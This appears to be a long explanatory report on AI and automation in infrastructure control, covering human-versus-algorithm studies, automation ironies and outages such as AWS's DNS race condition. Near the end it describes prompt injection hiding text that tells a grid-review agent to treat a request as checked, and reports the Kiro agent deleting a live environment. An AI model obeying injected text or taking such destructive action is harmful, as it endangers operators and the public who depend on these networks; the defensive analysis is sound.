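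The case against centralising these decisions is that data capture only part of what local people know. A smart meter can record that a home uses 300 watts, but not that the power runs an oxygen machine. Louisville's bus planners lost local knowledge when they largely excluded the district's transport specialists. Past behaviour is also a poor guide to a shortage nobody has experienced. Better software can also help local managers and households make their own decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves describe conditions that could still favour decentralisation, and warn that economic centralisation can concentrate political power.

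Machine learning probably strengthens the case for central control where sensors measure the important facts and mistakes show up quickly, as with water levels in tanks. It helps less with needs that people have never had a reason to reveal. Electricity markets combine central control with information from plant owners, who submit offers that a central operator uses to decide which plants run. But even perfect knowledge would not settle whether the two districts should get 80 and 20 or 50 and 50.

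### Who should set the weights

The people who bear the cuts should have a say in how to share them, usually through an elected government or a public regulator answerable to one. Engineers can explain what each rule would do, but neither their expertise nor a vendor's contract gives them the authority to decide whose losses count more. Elected bodies can neglect a minority, so residents need a way to appeal and a guaranteed minimum supply where the equipment allows it. The government or regulator has to settle these questions before an emergency, because a control room may have only minutes to prevent a blackout.

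To challenge a rule, people need to see the objective function and its weights, the source of any money values, and the categories of protected customers. They also need results for the alternatives the authority rejected. For example, a table showing that a fairer rota would cut off 3% more demand would let them argue about whether the added fairness justified the extra cuts. RAND recommends that regulators require power companies to report any use of AI in the electricity system, which would at least show the public where AI is used.

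After a shortage, utilities should publish when each neighbourhood lost and regained power, and whether the cause was a deliberate cut or damage. Lee and colleagues used phone data because they could not get detailed outage records from public sources or the power company. Utilities are reasonably concerned about the security risk of publishing exact maps of critical circuits, but they could give those maps to an independent auditor and publish only outage times by neighbourhood. Residents could then check whether the same places lost power each time.

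## Human operators compared with algorithms, and the two combined

A fair test of whether an algorithm or an expert better achieves an agreed objective would give both the same situations, information and time, and score them by the same rule. Hardly anyone has run such a test with expert infrastructure operators. The cooling trials used installed rules as their baseline, the comparisons in US electricity markets were between one kind of solver and another, and the vending-machine test had only one human participant. The closest comparisons come from air traffic control and the German grid.

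### Software takes the air traffic trainees' exam

Air traffic controllers allocate airspace. Each guides the aircraft in one block of airspace, called a sector, and hands them to the next controller at an agreed point and height. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes the goal as keeping people in the air and on the ground safe while traffic flows smoothly.

In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) gave two software agents a simulated version of the exam that trainees take at NATS, the UK's main air traffic control company. One agent, Hawk, follows rules that its developers wrote after interviewing experts. The other, Falcon, is an optimiser that searches for efficient flight paths. Each controlled traffic in three half-hour exercises while an instructor graded it, and a separate assessor then marked each skill satisfactory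 or unsatisfactory.

In January 2025, Falcon passed only in coordination, which covers handing aircraft over as agreed, and Hawk did not pass in any area. The developers then revised Hawk's rules using the assessors' comments. In a second exam in August, Hawk passed in coordination, planning and controlling but still failed on safety.

The course requires controllers to keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Assessors commented that both agents maintained this separation throughout, so a count of near misses would not include the safety failures. Those failures concern another requirement, that plans stay safe when something goes wrong. Suppose two aircraft will pass 7 miles apart if one of them turns on time. An airliner covers 7 or 8 miles a minute, so a turn made 30 seconds late could easily use up the 2-mile margin. If the controller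 first puts one aircraft 1,000 feet below the other, they stay separated even when the turn is late. Assessors listed six cases in which Hawk failed to ensure separation in this stricter sense.

The instructors' judgements were fairly consistent, with agreement of 0.64 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). At least seven instructors scored each of 19 runs, some by software agents and some by human trainees, and they agreed about as much on the agents as on the trainees.

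However, the exam sets the standard for a trainee after five months, not for an experienced controller, and the agents did not have to talk to pilots. Carvell and colleagues also describe only three exam exercises, so Hawk's second attempt may have repeated the situations that had guided its revisions. Neither agent was a learned control system or a language model, and other methods may do better. For now, human controllers make the decisions. The nearest thing to an automated decision-maker, a European prototype called ARGOS, is not yet in operation.

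### German grid planners and an optimiser

*Investigating Network Topology Optimization in the German Transmission Grid* compares an optimiser with real day-ahead plans made by people. The optimiser chooses how to switch connections in substations and adjusts the output of power stations. Calculations using real planning data showed that switching could in theory improve the objective function by as much as 50.7%. The switching measures in the real plans already achieved about 70% of that improvement. If a plan without switching scored 100, with lower scores better, the real plans would score about 65 and the optimiser about 49.

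The operators may not be able to close all of this gap, because the optimiser included only some of the technical and operating constraints that the researchers had identified. A plan that leaves out constraints may score better than the human one but be one that no operator would carry out. *InnOpTEM*, a research project that consulted planners and control-room staff from all four German grid operators, also had to leave some constraints out, partly because of their complexity.

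Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, looked for missing constraints by showing operators proposed switching plans and asking whether they would use them and, if not, why. They then turned the answers into constraints for the optimiser, which makes later comparisons fairer.

### When overrides add value

When people can override an algorithm, a company can measure whether their changes help. The best field experiments come from warehouses and shops, where there are many decisions and mistakes do little harm.

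At the warehouses of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, software tells workers which box to use for each order and how to arrange the items in it. In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, and that the departures increased packing time. Sometimes the worker had information that the software lacked and found a better solution. In other cases the instructions were too difficult or tedious to follow exactly. For example, if the software's plan fills 97% of a box, a worker who can't reproduce the arrangement may take a larger box and start again.

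The researchers still let workers depart from the instructions, but changed the algorithm. It learned to predict which packages workers would probably move to a larger box, and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. In a randomised experiment, the share of these packages that workers moved fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and the average time to pack them fell by 4.5%. Workers could override both of the algorithms being compared, so the experiment didn't test what would have happened if Alibaba had banned overrides.

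In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha tested merchants' overrides of a data-driven stocking tool at a car parts retailer. Merchants could change the tool's decisions because they might have information the tool lacked. The experiment randomly assigned stores for each product so that the tool's decisions could be compared with the merchants' under similar conditions. Overall, the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. They increased it for products with growing sales but reduced it for mature and declining ones.

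A likely reason is that a new part has little sales history, so a merchant who knows which cars are becoming popular can add information that the data lack. For a part that has sold for ten years, the data already contain most of what the merchant knows. Grid operators' overrides in California resemble the case of new parts, since many respond to constraints missing from the software's model.

More generally, suppose the algorithm is right in a share a of cases. A person corrects a share c of its errors, but also spoils a share f of its good decisions. Together they are right in

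a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

of cases, which is better than the algorithm alone only if (1 − a)c > a·f. Take someone who corrects half of the errors and spoils 5% of the good decisions. If the algorithm is right 70% of the time, this person raises accuracy to 81.5%. If it is right 95% of the time, the same person lowers accuracy to about 93%, because there are far more good decisions to spoil.

Accuracy weights every mistake equally, but infrastructure operators can't, because some mistakes do far more damage than others. If correcting an error prevents $10,000 of damage and a needless override costs $100, the person in the second case still saves about $245 per decision on average. A control room may reasonably keep a human check that makes most days slightly worse, but it needs evidence that the person catches the expensive errors. Retail experiments can't provide that evidence.

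### What 106 experiments found about combining people and AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a gap of 5 points.

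People with AI did better than people alone, with an average effect size (g) of 0.64. But the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, with an average g of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). A company that reports only the first comparison can claim success even if the AI would have done better alone.

The result depended strongly on who was better to begin with. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, with a g of 0.46. When the AI alone was better, adding people lowered performance, with a g of −0.54. One set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe used an AI with 73% accuracy on two different tasks:

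| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. A person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems they studied, so knowing when to trust the AI mattered a great deal. Explanations and confidence levels, which designers often add to help people judge this, made no significant difference on average.

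The type of task mattered too. The average g was −0.27 for decisions, in which participants chose from a fixed set of options. It was 0.19 for open-ended creation, such as producing a text or an image, although the range of uncertainty included zero (−0.09 to 0.48). Approving a dispatch plan is a decision, while drafting an emergency procedure is closer to creation. The most obvious remedy is to give people and AI separate parts of a task in advance, but only three experiments did this. Their average was also positive but very uncertain.

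These averages are a weak guide to any particular control room, because results varied enormously between experiments. Participants included doctors, students and people recruited online, and the scores usually measured ordinary accuracy rather than rare disasters. The AI systems tested are also old. If stronger systems more often outperform people alone, the same pattern implies that giving a human the final decision would worsen results more on average. But Hawk's failure on safety suggests that, in air traffic control, people were still better than at least that kind of software in 2025. The earlier experiments found gains from combining the two when people were better than the AI alone.

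Newer research is closer to operators' work but still includes few comparisons with experts. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) tested people directing several search drones with and without an agent that suggested next steps. Participants generally liked the agent, but its suggestions added to the tasks they already had from the drones. The researchers therefore measured workload as well as targets found and area covered. A grid operator already handling dozens of alarms could face the same trade-off.

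### The ironies of automation

Experiments like these usually last an hour or two, but working with automation for years changes the operators. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate the tasks they can specify, mostly routine ones. Operators keep the tasks that engineers could not automate, and must also monitor the automation and take over when it fails. As a result, the hardest cases go to people who have had little recent practice.

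Suppose ten control room operators handle 1,000 line overloads a year by hand, or 100 each. If software takes over 98% of them, each operator handles two a year, and those two are probably among the hardest. Operators who worked there before the software arrived can draw on that experience, but their successors cannot. Bainbridge pointed out that the most reliable automation may need the most operator training, because it gives operators the fewest chances to learn on the job.

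Checking the software's work is also difficult. If a company automates a decision because a computer can consider more factors than a person, an operator cannot repeat the full calculation in time. The operator can only judge whether the answer looks acceptable, which requires a good sense of how the system normally behaves.

Most of the measured evidence comes from aviation and driving rather than control rooms. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had volunteers perform several tasks in a flight simulator while automation monitored the engines. Participants detected about a third of the faults the automation missed when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it varied. Participants whose only task was to watch the engines did not have this problem, so complacency seems to depend partly on having competing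 work, which control-room staff nearly always have.

Lack of practice affects some skills more than others. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft well by hand, even if they rarely practised, but they had much more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. A grid operator in a similar position would remember how to open a switch but struggle to work out which one to open.

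People also need time to take over from an automated system. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when they were ready. The drivers took from about 2 to 26 seconds, and typically took longer when they had been reading. A driver must understand the traffic as well as hold the wheel. A control-room operator usually has more time than a driver but has to understand a much larger system.

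AI advisers can make these problems worse. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, warn that current decision-support tools often add monotonous monitoring. They recommend giving operators meaningful tasks and telling them how their decisions turned out. They drew on workshops with grid, rail and air traffic companies but did not test these recommendations.

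Regular manual operation is a more direct remedy where it is safe. If automation saves 10% of a plant's energy, running the plant by hand one day in 20 reduces the saving to 9.5%. But manual days would mostly give staff practice with routine cases, so they would still need simulator sessions for rare faults.

### How much time people have to decide

The right way to share work between people and software depends on how quickly decisions have to be made and how many there are. Mussi and colleagues describe a simple measure of the time available:

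last time to decide = deadline − time the action needs to take effect.

Suppose an overloaded line will disconnect automatically at 12:20, and the operator's remedy takes five minutes to carry out. The operator must decide by 12:15, so an alarm at 12:05 leaves ten minutes, enough to examine two proposals for four minutes each. Faster software would hardly help, because the human check takes nearly all the time. The adviser in *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) could already produce recommendations in less than a second.

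Workload also limits how many of the software's proposals a person can check. If software proposes n actions an hour and a person needs m minutes to check each one, checking takes up n × m / 60 of the person's time. Software that proposes new settings for a cooling plant every five minutes makes 12 proposals an hour. At two minutes each, checking them takes 40% of one person's time. Three such plants would take 120%, so the operator would have to approve some settings unread.

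| Arrangement | Where it is realistic | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every action | A manageable number of decisions with an hour or more to check them, such as day-ahead grid plans | Frequent small adjustments, especially across many sites |
| Software acts and a person can intervene | Frequent decisions whose mistakes build up slowly, such as cooling setpoints | Faults that cause harm before a person can notice and understand them |
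| A person decides with algorithmic advice | Decisions that need local knowledge, with time to compare options | More decisions than staff can work out themselves |

Human approval suits planned changes to airspace. Supervisors decide when to split a busy sector between two controllers or merge quiet ones, without an integrated tool. Mussi and colleagues report that supervisors make some of these decisions up to one or two hours ahead, for example when they know that the military will use part of the airspace. That leaves time to examine a proposed layout, ask for the reasons behind it and change it. Others follow a sudden staff shortage or an emergency and must be made within minutes. Approval protects much less then, because a supervisor with two minutes left may have no alternative plan ready. California's outage reviewers are in a better position because the software's report is ready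 before they begin work.

People already supervise automated plants and can intervene in them, and railway companies are exploring the same arrangement for rescheduling trains. In the most automated version that Mussi and colleagues describe, software detects a delay, chooses new routes or platforms and carries out the changes. Supervisors review overall performance and adjust settings, such as which trains have priority. People make far fewer decisions as a result. But a supervisor who changes priorities once a day is not checking each train movement, so the railway cannot rely on that person to catch individual errors.

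A supervisor can prevent a fault from doing harm only by noticing it, understanding it and acting in time. A supervisor who checks each of 20 sites once an hour will take half an hour on average to notice a fault that triggers no alarm. That may be acceptable for a large water tank that is slowly emptying, but not for an overloaded power line. Alarms shorten the delay only for faults that somebody thought to monitor. People can do little in emergencies that develop within seconds, so automatic equipment has to act without them, for example by disconnecting a power line.

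At TenneT, the Dutch grid operator, people currently control grid switching with advice from GridOptions, a tool the company developed. According to Viebahn, Kop and colleagues in *GridOptions Tool*, it recommends switching actions for the next day or later the same day. The tool showed that even simple switching could reduce line congestion by 10–20%, according to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025), but it covered only eight substations and was too slow for real-time use. The 10–20% figure measures the benefit of switching, not how well the tool chooses actions compared with an operator.

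Giving operators several plans probably preserves more of their skill than asking them to approve a single proposal, because comparing plans requires them to think about the grid. This works only if they do compare the plans. TenneT could check by occasionally changing the order of equally good plans and seeing whether operators still tend to pick the first one.

Railway companies are also considering the reverse arrangement, in which a dispatcher proposes a new schedule and the AI checks it for problems. The dispatcher keeps practising the difficult part of the job, while the software can quickly trace the effects on trains hundreds of kilometres away. This would be too slow for thousands of small adjustments, but it suits a large disruption in which the dispatcher has information the software lacks, such as how long a repair crew is likely to take.

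## How automated control fails, and how failures spread

Automatic equipment can act within seconds, so a fault in it can spread before anyone understands the first alarm. The best-documented failures of this kind involve conventional software and protection devices rather than AI. They still matter because a learned controller or a language-model agent would rely on the same sensors and networks and share equipment with other automatic systems.

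### Two automated processes in conflict

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other companies. On the night of 19 October 2025, an outage began in its Northern Virginia region and lasted about 14 and a half hours. It started in the software that directs traffic to DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on.

Computers find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), which translates a name into the numerical addresses of machines. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, two kinds of program kept those addresses current. A Planner regularly produced a new plan, which listed the machines to use and how much traffic each should get. Three Enactors copied the plans into DNS. They ran in separate locations so that one could carry on if another failed. The programs collided in this order:

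1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and began to apply it, but ran unusually slowly.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The second Enactor then started a clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. At the same time, the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and wrote its old plan over the new one.
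5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and DynamoDB's name no longer led to any machine.

Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which process acts first. The slow Enactor's check was correct when it ran but out of date by the time the Enactor changed DynamoDB's address. Repeating the check immediately before each change, and blocking other changes until that change was complete, would probably have prevented the collision. Having three Enactors protected AWS against the loss of any one of them but also made the collision possible.

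The automation could not repair the damage, because no Enactor could apply a new plan once the clean-up had deleted the one in use. Engineers traced the problem to DNS in 50 minutes. They had to get some of their own repair tools working again, but restored all the records by hand by 2:25 a.m. Pacific time. AWS then switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault.

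This was a failure of conventional automation, not AI. It shows that programs can cause an outage together even when each follows its own rules. AI agents that share control of equipment could interfere with each other in the same way, though this outage is no evidence of how often they would. Similarly, if two programs could set a water company's pump schedule, a delayed one might replace today's schedule with yesterday's, and a tank could run dry before anyone noticed.

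### Conditions outside experience

The original fault lasted less than three hours. Other systems then had to recover all at once, which caused most of the outage.

One of them was EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines. Its management software can start a new machine on a physical server only if it holds a "lease", a temporary record that the server is under its control. Many leases expired while the database was unreachable. When the database came back, the software tried to renew them all, but this took so long that requests expired before it could finish them. Retrying those requests made the queue longer.

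Suppose the software can renew 1,000 leases a minute, and 20,000 requests arrive together, each expiring after five minutes. The software completes the first 5,000. The other 15,000 then expire, and their senders add new requests to the back of the queue. If the software keeps working through the queue in order, it spends the next 15 minutes on expired requests, and by then the new ones have expired too, so it renews no more leases.

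AWS had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 a.m. its engineers limited incoming work and began restarting some of the management machines, which cleared the queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 a.m. AWS had tested the system at large scale, but is now adding tests of this kind of recovery.

A defect can also go unnoticed for months until conditions expose it. Microsoft's email and Teams services failed on 12 November 2026 because of a defect introduced in July, according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026), which summarises the company's preliminary findings. About 14% of the capacity of its traffic-routing servers was already out of use for another reason when a routine switch to backup equipment sent extra traffic through the rest. As servers stopped responding, the system moved their traffic to the others, until more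 than 80% were unresponsive.

Such a failure spreads because each server that fails shifts its load to the others, which makes them more likely to fail too. If 100 servers can each handle one unit of traffic and the total is 80 units, each is 80% full. With 14 servers out, the other 86 are 93% full, and a 10% rise in traffic takes them to 102%. If ten of them then fail, the remaining 76 are at 116%. Power lines can fail in sequence for the same reason.

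The next day, a communications failure stopped most flight departures in the United States. A contractor, L3Harris, had been replacing an old copper connection with fibre at a radio site in Arkansas. Equipment on the network began to receive about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds and became unstable, which disrupted radar feeds and radio contact with aircraft. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that the instability affected 17 of the 22 centres that manage traffic between airports. Departures resumed after nearly five hours, when L3Harris blocked the Arkansas site and a radar site in Texas.

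TMZ's *Massive Nationwide Ground Stop Cause Revealed After Flight Chaos* (2026) reports that L3Harris later blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, which the fibre upgrade had made worse. The company said this had happened despite years of testing. The US transport secretary said contractors had done the same maintenance thousands of times without trouble. A long record of success is good evidence only for the combinations of equipment and traffic it includes.

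Learned controllers can fail when conditions differ from those in their training data, a problem called distribution shift. The AWS and Microsoft outages show that hand-written software can also fail outside its usual conditions, so the fair question is which system does worse in them.

### False or missing input

A controller that reads a tank as half full will keep pumping even if the tank is overflowing. If the reading disappears, the software can detect the gap and stop the pump or call an operator. False readings are more dangerous because they look normal, and some, such as those from a drifting sensor, go wrong too gradually to trigger an alarm.

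During the AWS outage, the website where customers ask for support locked out legitimate customers. The site gets account details from another system, and its designers had arranged for it to keep working if that system did not respond. Instead, the system returned invalid information, which they had not planned for.

False readings also took working equipment out of service. AWS runs automatic health checks on its load balancers, which spread requests among servers, and removes any that seem to have failed. On the morning of 20 October, it was putting new servers into use before their network settings had arrived, so some checks failed on healthy equipment. The system removed that equipment, put it back when the next check succeeded, and removed it again.

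This extra work slowed the health checks, which triggered automatic switching away from whole locations. Some customers' applications then had too little capacity left, and connections failed. Engineers stopped the cycle at 9:36 a.m. by turning off the automatic switching, which brought all the healthy equipment back into service.

The protective system was therefore causing part of the outage. When a large share of the equipment seems to fail within minutes, a faulty check is often more likely than hundreds of separate breakdowns. AWS plans to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove in this way. The same reasoning applies to a pumping station, where shutting down one pump because of a vibration sensor is a minor precaution but shutting down every pump may leave a district without water.

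### Many controllers reacting alike

In a common-mode failure, many components fail at once from a shared cause. Suppose 100,000 homes have batteries that can each charge or discharge at 5 kW, and all of them respond to the same electricity price. If the price falls and they start charging together, demand rises by 500 MW, about as much as a medium-sized power station produces. If they had been discharging just before, the swing is 1,000 MW.

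The batteries' extra demand can also raise the price, so they all stop charging, the price falls and they start again. Each battery's decision would be sensible if it were the only one. Giving each a random delay of up to 30 minutes would add the 500 MW at about 17 MW a minute, which power stations can follow much more easily.

Shared software changes the risk even when the average failure rate stays the same. Suppose a grid relies on 100,000 batteries that supply 500 MW in total, and each has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, about 1,000 batteries fail every day and the grid loses about 5 MW, with little variation. If instead there is a 1% chance each day that a shared bug stops them all, the grid loses nothing on 99 days in 100 and all 500 MW on the other. The average loss is 5 MW in both cases, but only the second could threaten the grid, and a one-month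 trial would miss the bug about three times in four.

### The data centres that left the grid together

Similarly, at about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, data centres using roughly 1,500 MW disconnected from the eastern US grid within 82 seconds. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, investigated. Its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* does not name the state, but PJM lists an event of the same date and size in the area of Dominion Energy, Virginia's largest electricity utility.

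The trouble began when a lightning arrester, a device that protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a 230,000-volt line and caused a short circuit. Protective equipment disconnected the line within a twentieth of a second. It then tried to reconnect the line automatically, as it should, because many short circuits clear by themselves, but this one was permanent. The equipment at each end of the line made three attempts at staggered times, and the area's voltage dipped six times to between 25% and 40% of normal, for less than a tenth of a second each time.

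Data centres protect their computers from such dips by switching to batteries or flywheels, and usually return to the grid soon afterwards. But some also count the dips, typically moving to their backup supply after three within one minute and staying on it until someone reconnects them by hand. The first three dips came within 16 seconds. At the third, about 1,260 MW left the grid and stayed off for hours.

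The line equipment was following its normal sequence and the data centres were protecting their computers, so neither system had malfunctioned, but together they turned a fault on one line into a sudden loss of demand. If the reconnection attempts had been further apart, most of the data centres might have stayed connected. NERC now advises grid companies to consider such reactions when they set the timing of these attempts.

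Suddenly losing demand can be as difficult for a grid as losing a power station. Generation then exceeds demand, which raises the grid's frequency and the voltage on lightly loaded lines. When a large amount of demand disconnected in 2024, the frequency reached only 60.047 Hz, against a normal 60, and settled in about four minutes. Voltage rose to 7% above normal, and operators brought it down by switching off equipment that was supporting it. No serious harm followed, but operators had not expected such a large loss, because grid planners traditionally prepare for sudden losses of generation. Power Magazine points out that a data centre's own event log would not record any of this as a problem.

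A much larger event followed on 22 July 2026, when 2,970 MW of data centres disconnected from the grid after a line failed in Northern Virginia. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. PJM puts the overall drop at about 3,800 MW, the largest it has experienced, and says its control room brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes. Cryptocurrency mines react in similar ways, and NERC (2026) reviews them separately.

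The 2024 event also involved conventional automation. NERC attributes it to fixed protection settings and finds no role for AI. It shows that equipment can work well at each site but cause trouble when many sites respond to the same signal. Buildings using the same learned controller, or control rooms relying on the same language model, might share a mistake in the same way. But the event does not show that AI would make this worse. Controllers that learn from their own buildings might respond less uniformly than equipment with the same factory settings.

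### RAND's simulation of operators with AI

Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a RAND working paper, simulated what might happen as AI spread among the companies on a grid. The players are generators, which choose how much power to produce, and load aggregators, which choose how much demand to serve on behalf of many customers. Each tries to increase its own payoff. In simplified form, the score for the whole system is

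benefits to aggregators − cost of generation − λ · |demand + losses − generation|,

where λ is a large penalty for any mismatch between supply and demand.

At each step, one randomly chosen player may change its output or demand, unless a simulated network fault has cut it off. It picks action a with probability

exp(T · u(a)) / Σ exp(T · u(b)),

where u is the payoff from an action, the sum covers every action b that the player considers, and T sets how reliably it picks the best one. With a high T it nearly always does. With a lower T it makes more mistakes.

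Tapia and colleagues gave some players one of four advantages to represent AI:

| AI capability | How the simulation represents it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More options and information | Players with AI consider every possible action, while others consider only actions close to their current one | Many runs moved to a much worse equilibrium once enough players had AI |
| Faster decisions | Players with AI get a turn more often | Stable |
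| More reliable communication | Network faults cut off players with AI half as often | Stable |
| Better choices | Players with AI have a higher T | Stable |

The working paper reports 50 runs of 1,000 steps for each combination, with between one and 12 AI-equipped players of each type. The best possible score was close to zero. When few players could consider every option, runs ended at about −15,000 on average. As more players could do so, more runs drifted to around −4.5 million, and none of those that settled there recovered. The tipping point is unclear, because the paper gives the best-performing group three AI-equipped players of each type in one place and six in another.

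Considering more options was harmful because players sometimes chose badly. Suppose a power station should keep producing 50 MW. If it can change its output by only 5 MW at a time, its worst mistake is 5 MW, and another station can correct it on the next turn. If it can choose anything from 0 to 100 MW, its worst mistake is 50 MW, and a neighbour limited to 5 MW would need ten turns to correct it. While most players could make only small moves, they limited the damage.

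However, limiting every player to small moves did not produce the best result either. The score settled at about −970,000, far better than −4.5 million but much worse than when a few players could consider everything. In this simulation, the wider choice did harm only when many players had it, so a successful trial with a few companies would not have revealed the danger.

The numbers alone should not guide policy. The working paper has not been formally edited or peer reviewed, and it tests only one algorithm. Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the earlier model they built on. In their version, the bad equilibrium appeared even before they added AI, so it may partly reflect their own settings. The simulation also does not model power line overloads or cascading failures. Its "AI" is the same decision rule with a longer list of options, not a trained system. Real software might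 have more options and also make fewer mistakes, but the study changed one capability at a time, so it does not show how that combination would behave.

### Deliberate interference

An attacker who cannot reach a pump may still be able to control it by falsifying its controller's sensor readings. If a tank's level sensor falsely reports that the tank is nearly full, the controller stops the pump. Customers keep drawing water and the tank empties, while every screen in the control room looks normal. A learned controller that retrains on recent data has a further weakness, because false readings could still affect its decisions after the sensor is working properly again.

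Independent measurements make this harder. The volume in a tank should change by the amount that flows in minus the amount that flows out, so software can calculate

|reported change in volume − (inflow − outflow)|

and raise an alarm if the result exceeds the instruments' usual error. If a pump delivers 1,200 cubic metres in an hour and customers use 500, the tank should gain 700. A level sensor that reports a gain of only 100 disagrees with the flow meters by 600. The check does not identify the false instrument, but a pressure gauge at the bottom of the tank, or a person who goes to look, can settle the question.

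The instruments must be independent in practice, because adding more sensors gives little protection against a cause that affects all of them. If the level sensor and flow meters send their readings through the same device, someone who controls that device could falsify all the readings so that they agree. Three sensors of the same model can also share a defect.

Language-model agents can also mistake a sentence in a document for an instruction, because they receive both in the same form. This is known as prompt injection. Suppose an agent reviews requests to take power lines out of service, and one contains hidden text telling the agent to treat that request as already checked. If the agent obeys, it may leave the request out of its report, even if it is dangerous. Two lines that back each other up could then be out of service together, and the loss of a third could cause a blackout.

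An independent calculation also helps here, because a power-flow program that takes its data from the equipment records does not act on written instructions and would find the conflict however the request was worded. Restricting the agent's permissions limits the harm from a successful deception, just as it does when an agent exceeds its authority by mistake.

The danger has appeared at least in software development. In 2025 a malicious prompt turned up in an extension for Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant, according to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*. AWS blamed an access token with overly broad permissions. The extension helps programmers write code and does not operate equipment.

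### Two disputed outages involving AI tools

The closest reported case of an AI agent causing an outage by itself also comes from Amazon. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that AWS engineers had let Kiro, the company's coding agent, make changes without human intervention in December 2025. *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, by Jacobs, relays the report. Kiro reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment" of a system customers use to examine their costs. The interruption lasted 13 hours and affected parts of mainland China. Employees also said that another AI assistant had contributed to an earlier outage.

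Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that any other tool or a manual action could have had the same result. It said that the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions, brought no customer inquiries and did not affect computing or storage. A spokesperson told Reuters that the event was "brief", The Standard reports. Amazon called the claim of a second outage entirely false. Since the event, it has required a colleague's review before anyone gets access to live systems.

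These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the faulty permissions would explain how Kiro was able to delete a live system and Kiro's decision would explain why it did so. TechTarget notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* reports Amazon's statement that Kiro requests authorisation. That safeguard is useless if an engineer has already told the agent to proceed alone. Without a published log, outsiders cannot tell how much of the fault was Kiro's. Calling the incident user error is reasonable, but the label would fit almost any agent's failure, because a person always grants the permissions.

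A second dispute followed in March, after four serious incidents on Amazon's shopping website in one week, including a six-hour failure that blocked purchases. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that an internal document named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about them. Amazon says that none of the incidents involved code written by AI and that only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an out-of-date internal wiki.

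Even by Amazon's account, this failure came from false input. The AI tool based its advice on incorrect information in a wiki, and when the engineer followed it, the effects were wider than Amazon's systems should have allowed. Having a person make the final decision did not help, because the engineer trusted the advice.

### Has AI caused an infrastructure failure?

No operator or official investigator appears to have confirmed that an AI system itself caused a failure in a power, water or transport network. The US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said on television that AI was probably responsible for the outages of November 2026, but he was repeating the opinion of an unnamed contact in the technology industry, according to Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026). The head of the FAA said there was "zero evidence of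 anything AI-related" in the halt to flights, and Microsoft said AI agents had not caused its outage, IBTimes UK reports.

AI may have contributed indirectly to some of the outages. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a newspaper report on what bank executives and the National Security Agency told Congress. They said AI models were finding security flaws so quickly that organisations were rushing out fixes, and the updates overwhelmed their systems. The headline overstates AI's role, since hurried updates to old systems are a different cause from a bad decision by an AI system. *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026) relays a similar explanation from The Guardian, which also blamed decades-old infrastructure. Neither explanation accounts for the halt to flights, which L3Harris traced to its routers.

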